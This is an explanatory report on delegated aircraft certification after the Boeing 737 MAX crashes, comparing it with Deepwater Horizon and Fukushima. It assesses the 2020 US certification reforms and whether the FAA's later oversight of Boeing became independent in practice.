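# Reforms after delegated certification failures, and whether they restored independent oversight

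## What is delegated certification, and when is oversight independent?

In delegated certification, a regulator authorises people outside the agency, often the manufacturer's own employees, to make official findings that a product meets the rules. Aviation authorities use it widely, with engineers employed by an aircraft maker approving parts of a design on behalf of the state. Defenders say that nobody outside the company knows the product well enough to do the job, while critics say that a company should not certify itself. Specialists had argued about this for years before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

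Two other disasters had by then damaged the standing of safety regulators. In April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and in March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. In response, the US Department of the Interior broke up its offshore agency in 2010 and 2011, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. The US Congress rewrote aircraft certification law in 2020. Judging these reforms requires a definition of independence that can be applied to a particular agency. Governments need the same definition as they decide who should check frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

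### Why regulators delegate

Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, reported that the certification service of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had about 1,350 people overseeing about 1,600 manufacturers, on a budget of about $260 million a year. The Seattle office, which deals mainly with Boeing's airliners, had about 40 employees.

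Hiring alone would not close the gap. The company designed the aircraft, ran the tests and holds the results, so an outside engineer of equal ability would still start with years less knowledge of the aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, acknowledges that aviation authorities worldwide delegate to use what manufacturers' employees know, though it is severely critical of Boeing and the FAA. The FAA has delegated for more than fifty years, and has done so more heavily as aircraft have become more complex.

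The FAA also argues that having company employees handle routine, well-established tasks frees its own engineers to work on safety-critical and novel ones. This is sensible, but the regulator relies on the company's description of the design to decide which tasks are routine. An error or omission in that description can lead the regulator to treat a dangerous feature as routine.

The American system took its present form in 2005, when the FAA wrote Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) into its regulations. Under ODA, the FAA delegates certification tasks to a unit inside a company. The employees who make findings for the FAA are called unit members. When they find that a component complies with the rules, they act as the FAA's representatives, though the company still pays their salaries. The FAA can withdraw a delegation at any time and can change or reverse the unit's decisions.

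What a delegate can approve depends on the type of certificate. A type certificate approves a design, a production certificate allows a factory to build it, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft conforms to the design and is safe to fly. According to Elias, 13 companies had authority to do type certification work on their own products as of March 2021. Boeing's delegated authority covered all three kinds of certificate, though the FAA has at times taken back the final approval of particular models.

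### Four arrangements that are easily confused

People often use "self-certification" for any case in which a regulator relies on a company. The term covers at least four arrangements, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

Formal delegation transfers the finding itself. When a unit member signs, the signature has the force of the regulator's own.

When a regulator relies on operator-supplied data, it makes the finding itself but gets the facts from the company. Airlines, for example, must send the FAA reports of serious failures and defects, and FAA staff look for trends in them. The FAA also uses data from companies' safety management systems to decide where to look. These systems are formal processes for finding hazards, reducing risk and checking that the measures work. Relying on company data transfers no legal authority, but an official with false or incomplete facts can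 make a wrong decision in good faith.

Industry-written standards shift a company's influence to an earlier stage, the decision about what counts as safe. Elias gives the example of light-sport aircraft, small recreational aircraft that must meet industry consensus standards instead of standards set in regulation. For somewhat larger private aeroplanes, the FAA approves design standards that industry bodies have drafted. An inspector may then be entirely independent and still apply a rule that the inspected companies wrote.

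Third-party auditing uses a checker who belongs to neither the company nor the regulator, though the company may choose and pay the checker. In 2025, federal prosecutors agreed to drop a criminal charge against Boeing over the 737 MAX. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal let Boeing pick its own compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Such a consultant may do honest work, but one who hopes to be hired again has a reason to please the company.

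### The 737 MAX: what the FAA delegated and what Boeing withheld

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted further forward. This changed the aerodynamics, so the nose pitched up in one steep, high-speed turn that test pilots fly for certification but airline pilots would not normally encounter. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS could originally act only at roughly Mach 0.6 to 0.8. In March 2016 Boeing changed the design so that it could act from about Mach 0.2, which includes speeds flown just after take-off and before landing.

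On the two aircraft that crashed, the MCAS software relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle between the nose and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, MCAS pushed the nose down as if it were pointed too high. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and pushed it down again.

In September 2016, six months after the redesign, the FAA delegated certification of the flight control computer, including the MCAS logic, to Boeing. Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical, which would have drawn closer FAA scrutiny, according to the House Committee's staff. Novel work was therefore treated as routine, an error that the case for delegation has to rule out.

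Boeing also withheld information relevant to a decision that the FAA had not delegated. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decides how much training pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft. In a statement of facts attached to its 2025 agreement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. In June 2015, Boeing had told the group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn. Based on that description, the group provisionally chose "Level B" training in August 2016, which a pilot could finish on a tablet within hours. A stricter ruling would have required training in full-flight simulators, at great cost to the airlines, and would have made the aircraft harder to sell.

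In November 2016 one of the Boeing pilots found in a simulator that MCAS was acting at low speed, and he wrote to his colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither man told the regulators about the error. Boeing asked the group to strike MCAS from its report on pilot training, and the group agreed. The FAA approved the design in March 2017.

These admissions are strong evidence about Boeing, which signed them, but weaker evidence about any individual. No court has tried Boeing on the charge. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) left the dismissal of the charge in place, and a jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of related fraud charges in 2022.

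Accounts differ on how much the rest of the FAA knew. The Department of Justice says that Boeing disclosed the wider speed range to the FAA staff who judged airworthiness. According to Courthouse News, the inspector general, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, found that FAA employees involved in flight tests knew of the change, but certification engineers and training staff said they did not. AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) adds that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the modifications, which included a large increase in the software's power to lower the nose. The accounts are consistent if some people at the FAA heard about the change but nobody told the engineers who needed to know. According to the inspector general, the FAA did not see the full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

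The 737 MAX involved two of the four arrangements. Boeing employees certified the flight control computer under delegation, while FAA employees set the training requirement themselves, using information from Boeing. If Congress had abolished ODA in 2015, the FAA's training group would still have relied on the two Boeing pilots who supplied that information.

The House Committee's staff called the result regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Deceit alone does not show capture, since a company can lie to an independent regulator. The committee had better evidence in its finding that senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts over a rudder cable on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) was more restrained in a later audit, finding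 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process but that the process had gaps. That is in some ways more worrying, because it means the aircraft could be approved without anyone breaking the FAA's procedures.

### Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima

The central problem in the offshore case was competing mandates, which are conflicting duties held by one agency. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased tracts of seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. More leases and faster drilling brought in more money, while a strict safety ruling could delay both. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. Within weeks the department ordered the agency broken up.

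The Department of the Interior's July 2026 order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, acknowledges that the break-up was meant in part to address conflicts of interest between staff who regulated drilling and staff who collected its revenues. It also maintains that the disaster's root causes were mainly operational failures by companies, rather than how the government had organised its agency. The order was meant to recombine two of the bureaus created by the break-up, so the department had reason to play down the organisational fault. The argument is still fair to raise, because a conflict of interest can be real without having caused a particular accident.

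Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency had no revenue to collect, but its place inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power as national policy, weakened its independence. Its officials made their careers in that ministry and could hardly order an expensive shutdown without embarrassing their own superiors. Japanese law also gave the agency no clear power to order backfitting, which means requiring existing plants to meet new safety standards as a condition of operating.

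The Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission to investigate. Its July 2012 report judged the accident man-made, the result of collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The commission found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity. The agency knew that TEPCO had prepared no countermeasure and gave no specific instruction to prepare one. The commission also described how a separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had once decided that operators need not plan for a long loss of power, and had then asked the operators to write the justification. The report concluded that the utilities' greater expertise had reversed the regulatory relationship and made the regulators their captives.

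Only the aviation case is delegated certification in the strict legal sense. Officials at the Minerals Management Service approved drilling plans themselves, as officials at the Japanese agency did with reactors. In all three cases, though, the company held most of the knowledge, and the people making official decisions had some reason not to press the company too hard. At Boeing, the whole conflict of interest could exist in one person, who was both a company employee and an FAA representative, while in the other two cases it affected an entire agency or ministry.

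### Five tests of independence

Independence is easier to assess in parts. An overseer can do well on some of the following tests and badly on others.

1. Can the overseer refuse or stop an activity? The FAA passed when it grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and kept it out of service for 20 months, until it had approved changes to the software and to pilot training. The National Transportation Safety Board fails. It investigates crashes with great authority, but it can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to order them.

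2. Is it free of promotional duties? An agency whose only legal task is safety passes, provided that it does not answer to a ministry with a sales target. The Minerals Management Service failed because it earned revenue from the drilling that it policed.

3. Can it check facts itself? A regulator passes if its own engineers can obtain the flight software, fail a sensor in a simulator and watch what happens before they approve anything. The FAA's training group failed, because it took its picture of MCAS from Boeing's briefings.

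4. Does it have protected staff and money? Inspectors pass if a levy fixed by law pays their salaries and nobody may dismiss or demote them for an unwelcome finding. An ODA unit member fails when the manager who wants the aircraft certified by Friday also decides on promotions.

5. Is it hard to abolish or weaken? An agency that a legislature founded by statute passes, at least in part, since dissolving it takes a public vote. The split of the Minerals Management Service fails. It rested on orders by the Secretary of the Interior, and in July 2026 a later Secretary recombined the leasing and safety bureaus by another order, which took effect on the day he signed it.

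The tests cannot be added into a single score, because failing one can undermine a pass on another. The power to refuse is of little use to an overseer that cannot discover the facts that would justify refusing, and even an overseer with good facts can do little with them if it loses its budget after the first refusal.

### Independence on paper and in conduct

Each of the five tests can be applied to the legal text or to what people did, and the results may differ. The FAA, for example, describes its delegates as "legally distinct from and act[ing] independent of the organizations that employ them". But when Boeing surveyed its unit members in November 2016, 39 per cent said that they had experienced undue pressure. Elias reports that a quarter had felt it from outside their direct line of management. The survey measured perceptions and cannot show how many findings the pressure changed.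 Even so, with so many reporting pressure, the unit members were not working with the independence that the FAA describes.

Oversight can fail even when individual unit members are willing to speak up. The House Committee's staff found that some members had noticed important safety matters on the 737 MAX and raised them inside Boeing, but did not tell the FAA because no rule required them to. In its 2021 audit, the inspector general's office likewise faulted the structure of Boeing's unit more than the people in it, and concluded that this structure did not ensure adequate independence.

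A regulator can also have a power and not use it. In the weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA calculated that the 737 MAX, without a software fix, would suffer about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The expected death rate was 2.68 per million flight hours, some 27 times what the agency accepted for large airliners. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft then. Instead it relied on a revised pilot procedure, which it judged good enough until July 2019, while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash happened in March 2019, and even after that, China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did.

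One can defend the late 2018 decision as an honest misjudgement of how pilots would cope, and the figures alone cannot show whether deference to Boeing influenced it. An agency's conduct is generally harder to judge than the statute it works under, because its willingness to refuse only shows when refusing is difficult, and that may not happen for years.

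## What did the 2020 aircraft certification law change?

The U.S. Congress's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020) mainly changed what the FAA knows about a design and how much control it has over the company employees who certify on its behalf. Congress could change those things by law, but no statute can make an agency willing to ground an aircraft. The Act became law on 27 December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again. Congress passed it as part of a spending bill that also carried pandemic relief, as the Eno Center for Transportation noted in *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. The Act kept ODA in place and moved very little work from manufacturers to the FAA.

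### The 2018 rules that Congress repealed

The law's sharpest change was to repeal provisions of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 that had pressed the agency to delegate as much as it could. The 2018 act took effect on 5 October, the same month as the Lion Air crash. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* preserve the repealed wording. The FAA had to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's approved procedures manual. It could limit a function only after delegating it, and only if an inspection or other investigation showed that safety and the public interest required a limit. It then had to help the company return to "full authority status". A company could also ask the FAA to lift older limits that a risk analysis rated low or medium risk, and the agency had to agree unless it had documented concerns about the company's performance.

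In effect, an FAA office with doubts about a company had to delegate to it first and look for grounds to withdraw the delegation later. Congress repealed all of these requirements in 2020. According to Elias, it also repealed two provisions that set objectives for the FAA to certify aircraft faster, partly by making full use of delegation, and required metrics to track its progress. An agency that Congress measures on speed has a mildly competing mandate, even if safety is its only formal duty.

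The 2018 rules cannot explain the MAX's certification, because the FAA delegated the MCAS work in 2016 and approved the aircraft in 2017. But they are evidence of the direction Congress was pushing before the crashes. The Code still requires the FAA's ODA office to lift a limit "immediately" if a reassessment finds that the company's performance meets its objectives, though Congress added wording that lets the office decide when to reassess.

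### Control over unit members

Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve every new unit member at companies that design aircraft or their engines. It has 30 days to accept or reject the company's nominee, may not hand that decision back to the company, and can withdraw its approval at any time. Congress also ordered a review of whether the people already serving at airliner manufacturers met new minimum qualifications. These cover technical skill, knowledge of the rules, past enforcement trouble and "good moral character", but not financial ties to the manufacturer. The Act requires a unit member to be an employee, contractor or consultant of the company that holds the delegation, or to work for one of its suppliers, so the conflict of interest that worried critics of ODA is now a legal requirement.

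Congress tried to limit the conflict by forbidding supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with unit members, with a personal fine for those who do. The Act defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior", such as threats, that a reasonable person would take as an attempt to sway the unit member improperly, or as ordinary company duties that conflict with the certification work. The ban plainly covers a manager who shouts at a unit member, but it is much less likely to cover one who quietly passes over a stubborn engineer for promotion two years later, and such pressure leaves little evidence.

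A unit member must report interference to an office inside the company, even though the complaint is about the company. That office investigates and then sends the FAA the case with its own findings. The manufacturer may not forbid unit members to contact FAA staff directly, so they can also raise the complaint that way.

For makers of large airliners and their engines, the FAA must also assign its own safety staff to advise the unit members who make findings. Advisors keep in regular contact with these members, explain FAA policy and monitor whether their work follows it. Congress set no limit on how many unit members one advisor may have, so how closely they are supervised depends on how many staff the FAA has available. The Act also requires an audit of each company's ODA unit at least once every seven years, so audits can be further apart than the three years between the 737 MAX's MCAS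 redesign and its second crash.

### What the manufacturer must disclose

The law's disclosure rules most directly address what went wrong with MCAS. A company that seeks or holds a type certificate for an airliner must give the FAA safety-critical information about it, even where the FAA has delegated the finding. This information includes the design, purpose and possible failures of any system that changes the aircraft's path or speed without a command from the pilots. It also includes any poor handling quality that meets the regulations only because the company added software to correct it. MCAS fits the first description and arguably the second.

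After its first submission, the company must report any discovery or design change that would materially alter what it told the FAA. The FAA must set several milestones at which it checks whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. It must also ensure that flight manuals describe these automatic systems and what pilots should do when one fails.

A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the price of one airliner. The sanction on individuals may deter more. The FAA must revoke any airline transport pilot certificate held by a person who knowingly makes a false statement about these matters while acting for the company. This clause brings to mind Boeing's two technical pilots.

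Congress also targeted the commercial motive for such a lie. According to Elias, a manufacturer may not promise a buyer a particular level of pilot training before the FAA has set the requirement, unless it includes a prominent disclaimer. It also may not offer rebates tied to how much training pilots will need.

### The limit on delegation

The Act restricts delegation for any airliner feature, including a novel one, whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human factors, such as how quickly pilots will recognise a fault and how they will respond, before it can delegate the finding that such a feature complies.

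The FAA must validate the assumptions about pilots before it delegates, a narrower requirement than critics of delegation would want. Once it has done so, it may let the company certify even a novel feature that could bring down the aircraft. It may also skip the review if it decides that the task is routine. That exception reopens the gap that let MCAS through, though the disclosure rules narrow it because the agency should now have the design details when it decides.

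The FAA has also done a poor job of validating assumptions about pilots itself. Elias summarises a December 2020 report by the majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, which found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilot reaction times during the MAX's recertification. At least one FAA pilot appeared to have gone along with it. These are the findings of one party's staff, but if they are right, the manufacturer shaped the result even though government employees ran the tests.

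### FAA staff and whistleblowers

Several provisions cover the FAA's own staff. An FAA supervisor may not help oversee a manufacturer that employed him or her within the past year. A manufacturer may not let a former FAA inspector or certification official represent it before the agency for two years if that person was responsible for inspecting the company. A single letter or phone call on a particular matter counts as representation. The former official may still work for the manufacturer and advise colleagues on how to deal with the FAA.

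Congress also banned bonuses to FAA employees for meeting certification deadlines and created a formal appeals process. FAA engineers can now appeal when their managers side with a manufacturer, and manufacturers can appeal decisions against them. Officials hearing an appeal must disclose any private contact with the company. The last appeal goes to the head of the FAA, who may decline to hear it, and neither side can take the result to court. The process creates a written record, but an engineer who distrusts the agency's leadership must still appeal to that leadership.

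The Act bars manufacturers, contractors and suppliers from dismissing employees, or penalising them in pay or conditions, for reporting actual or alleged violations of aviation safety rules to their employer or the government. An engineer who reports a design they believe is lawful but dangerous is less clearly protected. This matters because the inspector general found that the MAX's certification had followed the established process.

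### One software change, before and after

Suppose a manufacturer is developing a new version of an existing airliner. One function in its flight-control software moves the horizontal stabiliser without a command from the pilots. Halfway through the programme, the engineers extend this function to low speeds.

Under the law in force from October 2018 to December 2020, the manufacturer submitted the certification documents. If its procedures manual covered flight-control software, the FAA had to delegate the work, and a member of the manufacturer's own unit found that the changed function complied. The law did not list which facts about automatic systems the company had to send the FAA. The agency could refuse the certificate, but it had no reason to if nobody mentioned the change. To take back only that finding, it first needed an inspection or investigation that justified limiting the delegation.

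Under the Act, the manufacturer must begin with a single document listing every new system and intended change it knows of. It must also send the FAA a system safety assessment, an analysis of what each failure of the function would do to the aircraft. If its engineers extend the function to low speeds, the manufacturer must report that too.

The Act also required the FAA to write rules by December 2022 that would make manufacturers update the assessment after each significant change and use realistic pilot reaction times. Staff from both the certification service and the Flight Standards Service, which works on pilot training, must review the assessment. This shared review should make it less likely that one part of the FAA knows about a change that another has missed, as the Justice Department says happened with MCAS.

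Once the FAA has checked the assumptions about pilots, it can still delegate the finding of compliance to a unit member at the company, so the person who makes the finding may hold the same job as before. However, the FAA must now have approved any recently appointed member and assigned an advisor.

The power to stop the change has grown modestly. The FAA could already refuse the certificate, and it can now also keep the finding for itself from the outset, without evidence of a fault. The unit member can decline to sign and can call the FAA about the function. However, the disclosure rules require only the company, not the individual unit member, to disclose the function, which leaves open a gap that House investigators had found in the MAX case.

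### What the Act left to the FAA and the manufacturer

The manufacturer still employs and pays its unit members. The FAA controls who joins the unit, but it has no general say when the company moves a member to a worse job. Unit members' position has improved only slightly by the test of protected staff and money.

The FAA also still decides how much to delegate. Congress removed the pressure to delegate everything but did not list any findings that the agency must always make itself. One FAA administrator could lawfully keep every finding on flight controls, and a successor could hand nearly all of them to the manufacturer after the required check on human factors, without a new vote in Congress. The repeal of the 2018 rules is valuable but fragile, because it restored the FAA's discretion but nothing in the Act ensures that the agency will use it.

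The FAA also needs staff to exercise its discretion. The Act authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and other experts. The yearly amount is about a tenth of the certification service's annual budget. An authorisation doesn't provide the money, but only permits a later Congress to do so.

### Implementation since 2020

The most ambitious requirement, safety management systems, has also been among the slowest to be carried out. Congress wanted every company that both designs and builds aircraft or engines to have such a system, to include in it a confidential channel for employees to report hazards, and to send the FAA a summary of those reports twice a year. The FAA had to start writing the rule within 30 days and finish within two years of starting, or by about January 2023. Manufacturers had until the end of 2024 to put their systems in place.

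The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Aviation Programs* (2025) dates the final rule to 26 April 2024, some fifteen months late. The rule gives existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply, more than two years after the date in the Act. Elias warned in 2021 that the FAA lacks an obvious way to measure whether a company's safety management has made its aircraft safer, so even after manufacturers comply, it will be hard to tell whether the systems work.

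In December 2022 Congress relaxed one of the Act's deadlines. Starting two years after enactment, the Act barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner whose crew-alerting system did not distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and help pilots decide what to deal with first. The 737 MAX's older system did not meet this requirement. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 already had their certificates, but the delayed MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smaller and larger versions, were about to miss the deadline. Congress exempted every aircraft whose manufacturer had applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In exchange, according to the Congressional Research Service, it required two safety enhancements on every MAX, including those already in service, to improve the alerts and let pilots silence some that might distract them.

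There is a decent safety argument for the exemption. Without it, pilots who switch between versions of the MAX would have to read alerts in two different ways, and the deal also brought improvements to aircraft that the original deadline did not cover. But Boeing's customers also wanted the versions to match for commercial reasons, much as they had wanted to avoid simulator training for the MAX. Congress set the deadline aside the first time it might have forced Boeing to do a redesign. This also qualifies the fifth test of independence, because although a statute is harder to weaken than an administrative order, Congress weakened this one within two years, again in a year-end spending law.

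The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 118–63* (2024), the next reauthorisation law, mostly extended and refined the 2020 Act. Signed on 16 May 2024, it requires ethics training for unit members within 60 business days of their appointment and every year after that. The training covers the ban on interference and how to report it. The FAA must bring manufacturers, unit members and its own specialists together at least every two years to share good practice. The law also extends the funding authorisation for approving unit members to 2028 and requires the inspector general to review the FAA's whistleblower office every five years.

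One addition in the 2024 law may weaken outside scrutiny by barring the FAA from publicly releasing any information that a company submits in connection with a safety management system, unless the details that identify its source have been removed. The usual defence is that employees report hazards more freely if they know the reports will stay private. That is plausible, but outsiders must then rely on the FAA's own account of whether a company's system is any good.

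A year later, Baker, Mcintosh and Heibeck gave Congress a favourable account in *Testimony Of FAA Before The U.S. House Of Representatives*. They said the FAA was maintaining rigorous oversight of Boeing's manufacturing, including its safety management system, and reported new guidance for inspectors on the risks of changing a factory's production rate. They gave no figures on unit members the FAA had rejected, complaints of interference or fines, which would be better evidence that the 2020 provisions have any effect.

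### Should manufacturers certify at all?

The case for ending delegation is that unit members still decide, on the public's behalf, whether their employer may sell its product. The Act's safeguards cannot remove this conflict of interest, and most depend on someone noticing pressure, proving it and being willing to complain. Government engineers can also be pressured, but the manufacturer does not set their pay or decide their promotions. On this view, the FAA should make the findings itself and charge manufacturers for the work if necessary.

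One argument for keeping delegation is that the FAA has too few people who know the aircraft. Elias cites a November 2020 audit by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, which found that the FAA had made only limited efforts to identify gaps in the skills of its inspectors and engineers. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that about 1,200 FAA employees were expected to leave that year through resignation incentives and retirement. Inspectors were not eligible for the incentives, but the departures could include senior technical experts. Elias also points out that delegated work can continue during a partial government shutdown, while work that needs the FAA may have to wait.

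Defenders can add that the FAA has also failed at work it does itself, in the training decision for the MAX and, if the Senate investigators are right, in the later simulator tests.

These are strong arguments against abolishing delegation outright, at least until the FAA has far more engineers. Most of the many compliance findings for a new airliner concern familiar parts and established methods. The arguments are weaker for delegating the few that concern software able to move a control surface without the pilots' command. The FAA could make those few findings itself, using the information that manufacturers must now disclose, and still delegate the rest. The Act allows this, but a stronger law would have required it and also given the FAA a veto over the demotion or removal of unit members who make the remaining findings.

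## Did the FAA's oversight of Boeing become more independent in practice?

Oversight of Boeing changed visibly after the MAX crashes. The FAA took over the final approval of every new 737 MAX in November 2019 and every new 787 in February 2022. It ran far more factory audits than its rules required and put more inspectors on site after an accident in January 2024, and Boeing reorganised its ODA unit. Yet the FAA still depended on Boeing for much of its information about the factories, and unit members could still suffer for an unwelcome finding. In July 2026 the FAA gave the final approvals back to Boeing, relying on a comparison that supported only a narrow conclusion.

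### What the expert panel found inside Boeing

The 2020 Act required a panel of experts to review safety at companies that design and build airliners under ODA, which in practice meant Boeing. The panel worked from March 2023 to February 2024 and reported its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel's members included two NASA specialists and several FAA employees, one of whom managed the agency's Boeing certification office. The panel was therefore not independent of the FAA, though it criticised both the agency and Boeing.

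The members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two unions. They also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from line workers to a board member. However, every request went through two Boeing contacts, non-disclosure agreements kept proprietary material out of the published report, and some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The findings are good evidence of the kinds of pressure people experienced, but they don't include an estimate of how common each kind was.

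Boeing's ODA unit had more than 1,000 people, who inspected aircraft, approved designs and witnessed tests for the FAA. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's management from the company's design engineers and business divisions, and in 2022 it set up an ombudsperson programme to advise unit members. The panel concluded that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

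Part of the reorganisation had not taken effect. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still answered to the old ones, and Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. The company supervisor with authority over each engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of that engineer's work for the FAA.

Some unit members told the panel that their managers had begun to treat them differently or had given them new assignments they had not asked for. The Act's ban on interference is unlikely to cover such pressure. Across Boeing, managers who set pay and handled discipline might also have to investigate safety reports from their own staff. Employees doubted that the company's reporting portal was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, which works unless the concern is about that manager.

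Boeing had taken many steps to protect the unit, but it supplied no measurements of their effect when the panel asked for them. The steps may have worked, but nobody could show in 2024 that they had.

FAA employees also described to the panel cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's own oversight team and Boeing's unit members, without consulting either. A unit member who resisted the company could therefore still be overruled by the regulator. FAA staff had also asked unit members for information about suppliers and quality control that lay outside their delegated tasks. The agency would have had less need to ask if it had good sources of its own. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone, in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), a short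 statement posted that September.

### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 lost a door plug while climbing through about 14,800 feet. A door plug is a section of fuselage that fills an unused exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely in Portland. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier.

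The door plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was missing the four bolts that should have held it in place. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug so that damaged rivets could be removed, and closed it without the bolts. Boeing's procedure for removing parts was meant to ensure that workers documented the removal and put the parts back. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in June 2025 that the probable cause of the accident was Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow that procedure consistently (*In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282*).

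The board also named the FAA's "ineffective compliance enforcement surveillance and audit planning activities" as a contributing factor. Boeing had repeatedly broken the same removal procedure, and the FAA neither adequately recognised the pattern nor made the company correct it. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, called the FAA "the absolute last barrier of defense" (Fox Business, *NTSB blames Boeing, FAA in terrifying Alaska Airlines door blowout*).

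The accident suggests that taking certification away from the manufacturer is not enough. Only FAA employees could issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX at the time, so the FAA, not Boeing, had certified this aircraft as safe to fly. An independent inspector at the end of production did not catch a mistake that workers had made earlier on the line.

The NTSB addressed 11 of its 19 new recommendations to the FAA. It called for better systems for planning audits and spotting repeated faults, inspector access to records more than five years old, and an independent review of Boeing's safety culture. The FAA replied that it would consider the recommendations carefully and that it had "fundamentally changed how it oversees Boeing" since the accident, CBS News reported.

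The FAA temporarily grounded some MAX aircraft, demanded a plan from Boeing within 90 days and refused to let the company expand 737 production until quality improved. According to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), the agency also expected to have added 55 inspectors at Boeing and its fuselage supplier Spirit AeroSystems by the end of that year. The production limit showed that the FAA could refuse Boeing something it wanted, but it was less clear whether the agency could find a problem before an accident exposed it.

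### More than 300 audits

At the request of members of Congress, the Department of Transportation began investigating that question in July 2022. Its Office of Inspector General published the results in October 2024 in *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*.

FAA policy required 18 audits a year of Boeing and all its suppliers combined, or 54 over fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The agency completed more than 300 in that period, but serious production faults kept appearing.

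The quota did not reflect how many processes there were to check. Final assembly alone involves more than 2,400 processes for the 737 and 4,400 for the 787. If 300 audits had each examined a different assembly process, they would have covered less than 5 per cent of the total. This is only a rough estimate, because an audit may cover several processes and many took place at suppliers. The FAA could not have produced a better figure from its audit database, because the database tracked a process only if an inspector found something wrong with it. Inspectors therefore could not look up which processes nobody had checked, and managers could not calculate how often a check found a fault.

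Inspectors also chose what to check haphazardly. FAA managers assigned the audits, but inspectors decided what to examine, based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor. A senior FAA official told the auditors that new inspectors often had narrow experience and picked the areas they knew. Inspectors seldom came unannounced or outside the first shift on weekdays, though Boeing did some work, such as pressurising and moving aircraft, when fewer people were around. Boeing could also reschedule a task without notice. At the 787 plant, the company had data on which areas and shifts produced the most rework, but the inspectors who rated risk there did not ask for it, and no rule required them to. A few audits aimed at the areas most likely to have faults may reveal more than many audits of familiar work during office hours.

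When inspectors did find faults, they usually treated them as isolated. They recorded 107 faults in inspection and testing at the 737 plant over the three years and classed only three as systemic. One of the faults they treated as isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. If they classed a fault as isolated, Boeing might not have to look for its root cause. When the FAA did receive a root cause, it did not always press for a meaningful one. At least three times, it accepted "institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset" as the explanation for repeated failures at a supplier, along with corrective actions that addressed inspections but not the mindset.

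Boeing itself disclosed about 63 per cent of the nearly 1,100 cases of noncompliance in those years. Disclosure is useful, and the FAA forgoes fines to encourage it. The high share could mean that Boeing was candid, the FAA was missing problems, or both.

The 787's fuselage provides some evidence that the FAA was missing production problems. A first article inspection checks parts from a new production process to show that the process can make them to the design. Only one of the seven fuselage sections had a complete inspection, and it was the only section without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did its first such inspection on the 534th section it built. The FAA manager overseeing 787 production told the auditors that he or she had not known Boeing was using sections without complete inspections. Seven sections are too few to prove that the missing inspections caused the errors,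 but the FAA could have used the inspection records to decide which sections to examine.

The FAA had also learned little from Boeing's safety management system. It had audited the system only once, in June 2021, six months after Boeing put it in place, and found no violations. The DOT Office of Inspector General later learned that Boeing kept all findings from its factory quality system out of the safety system, though Boeing had promised in 2015 to connect the two.

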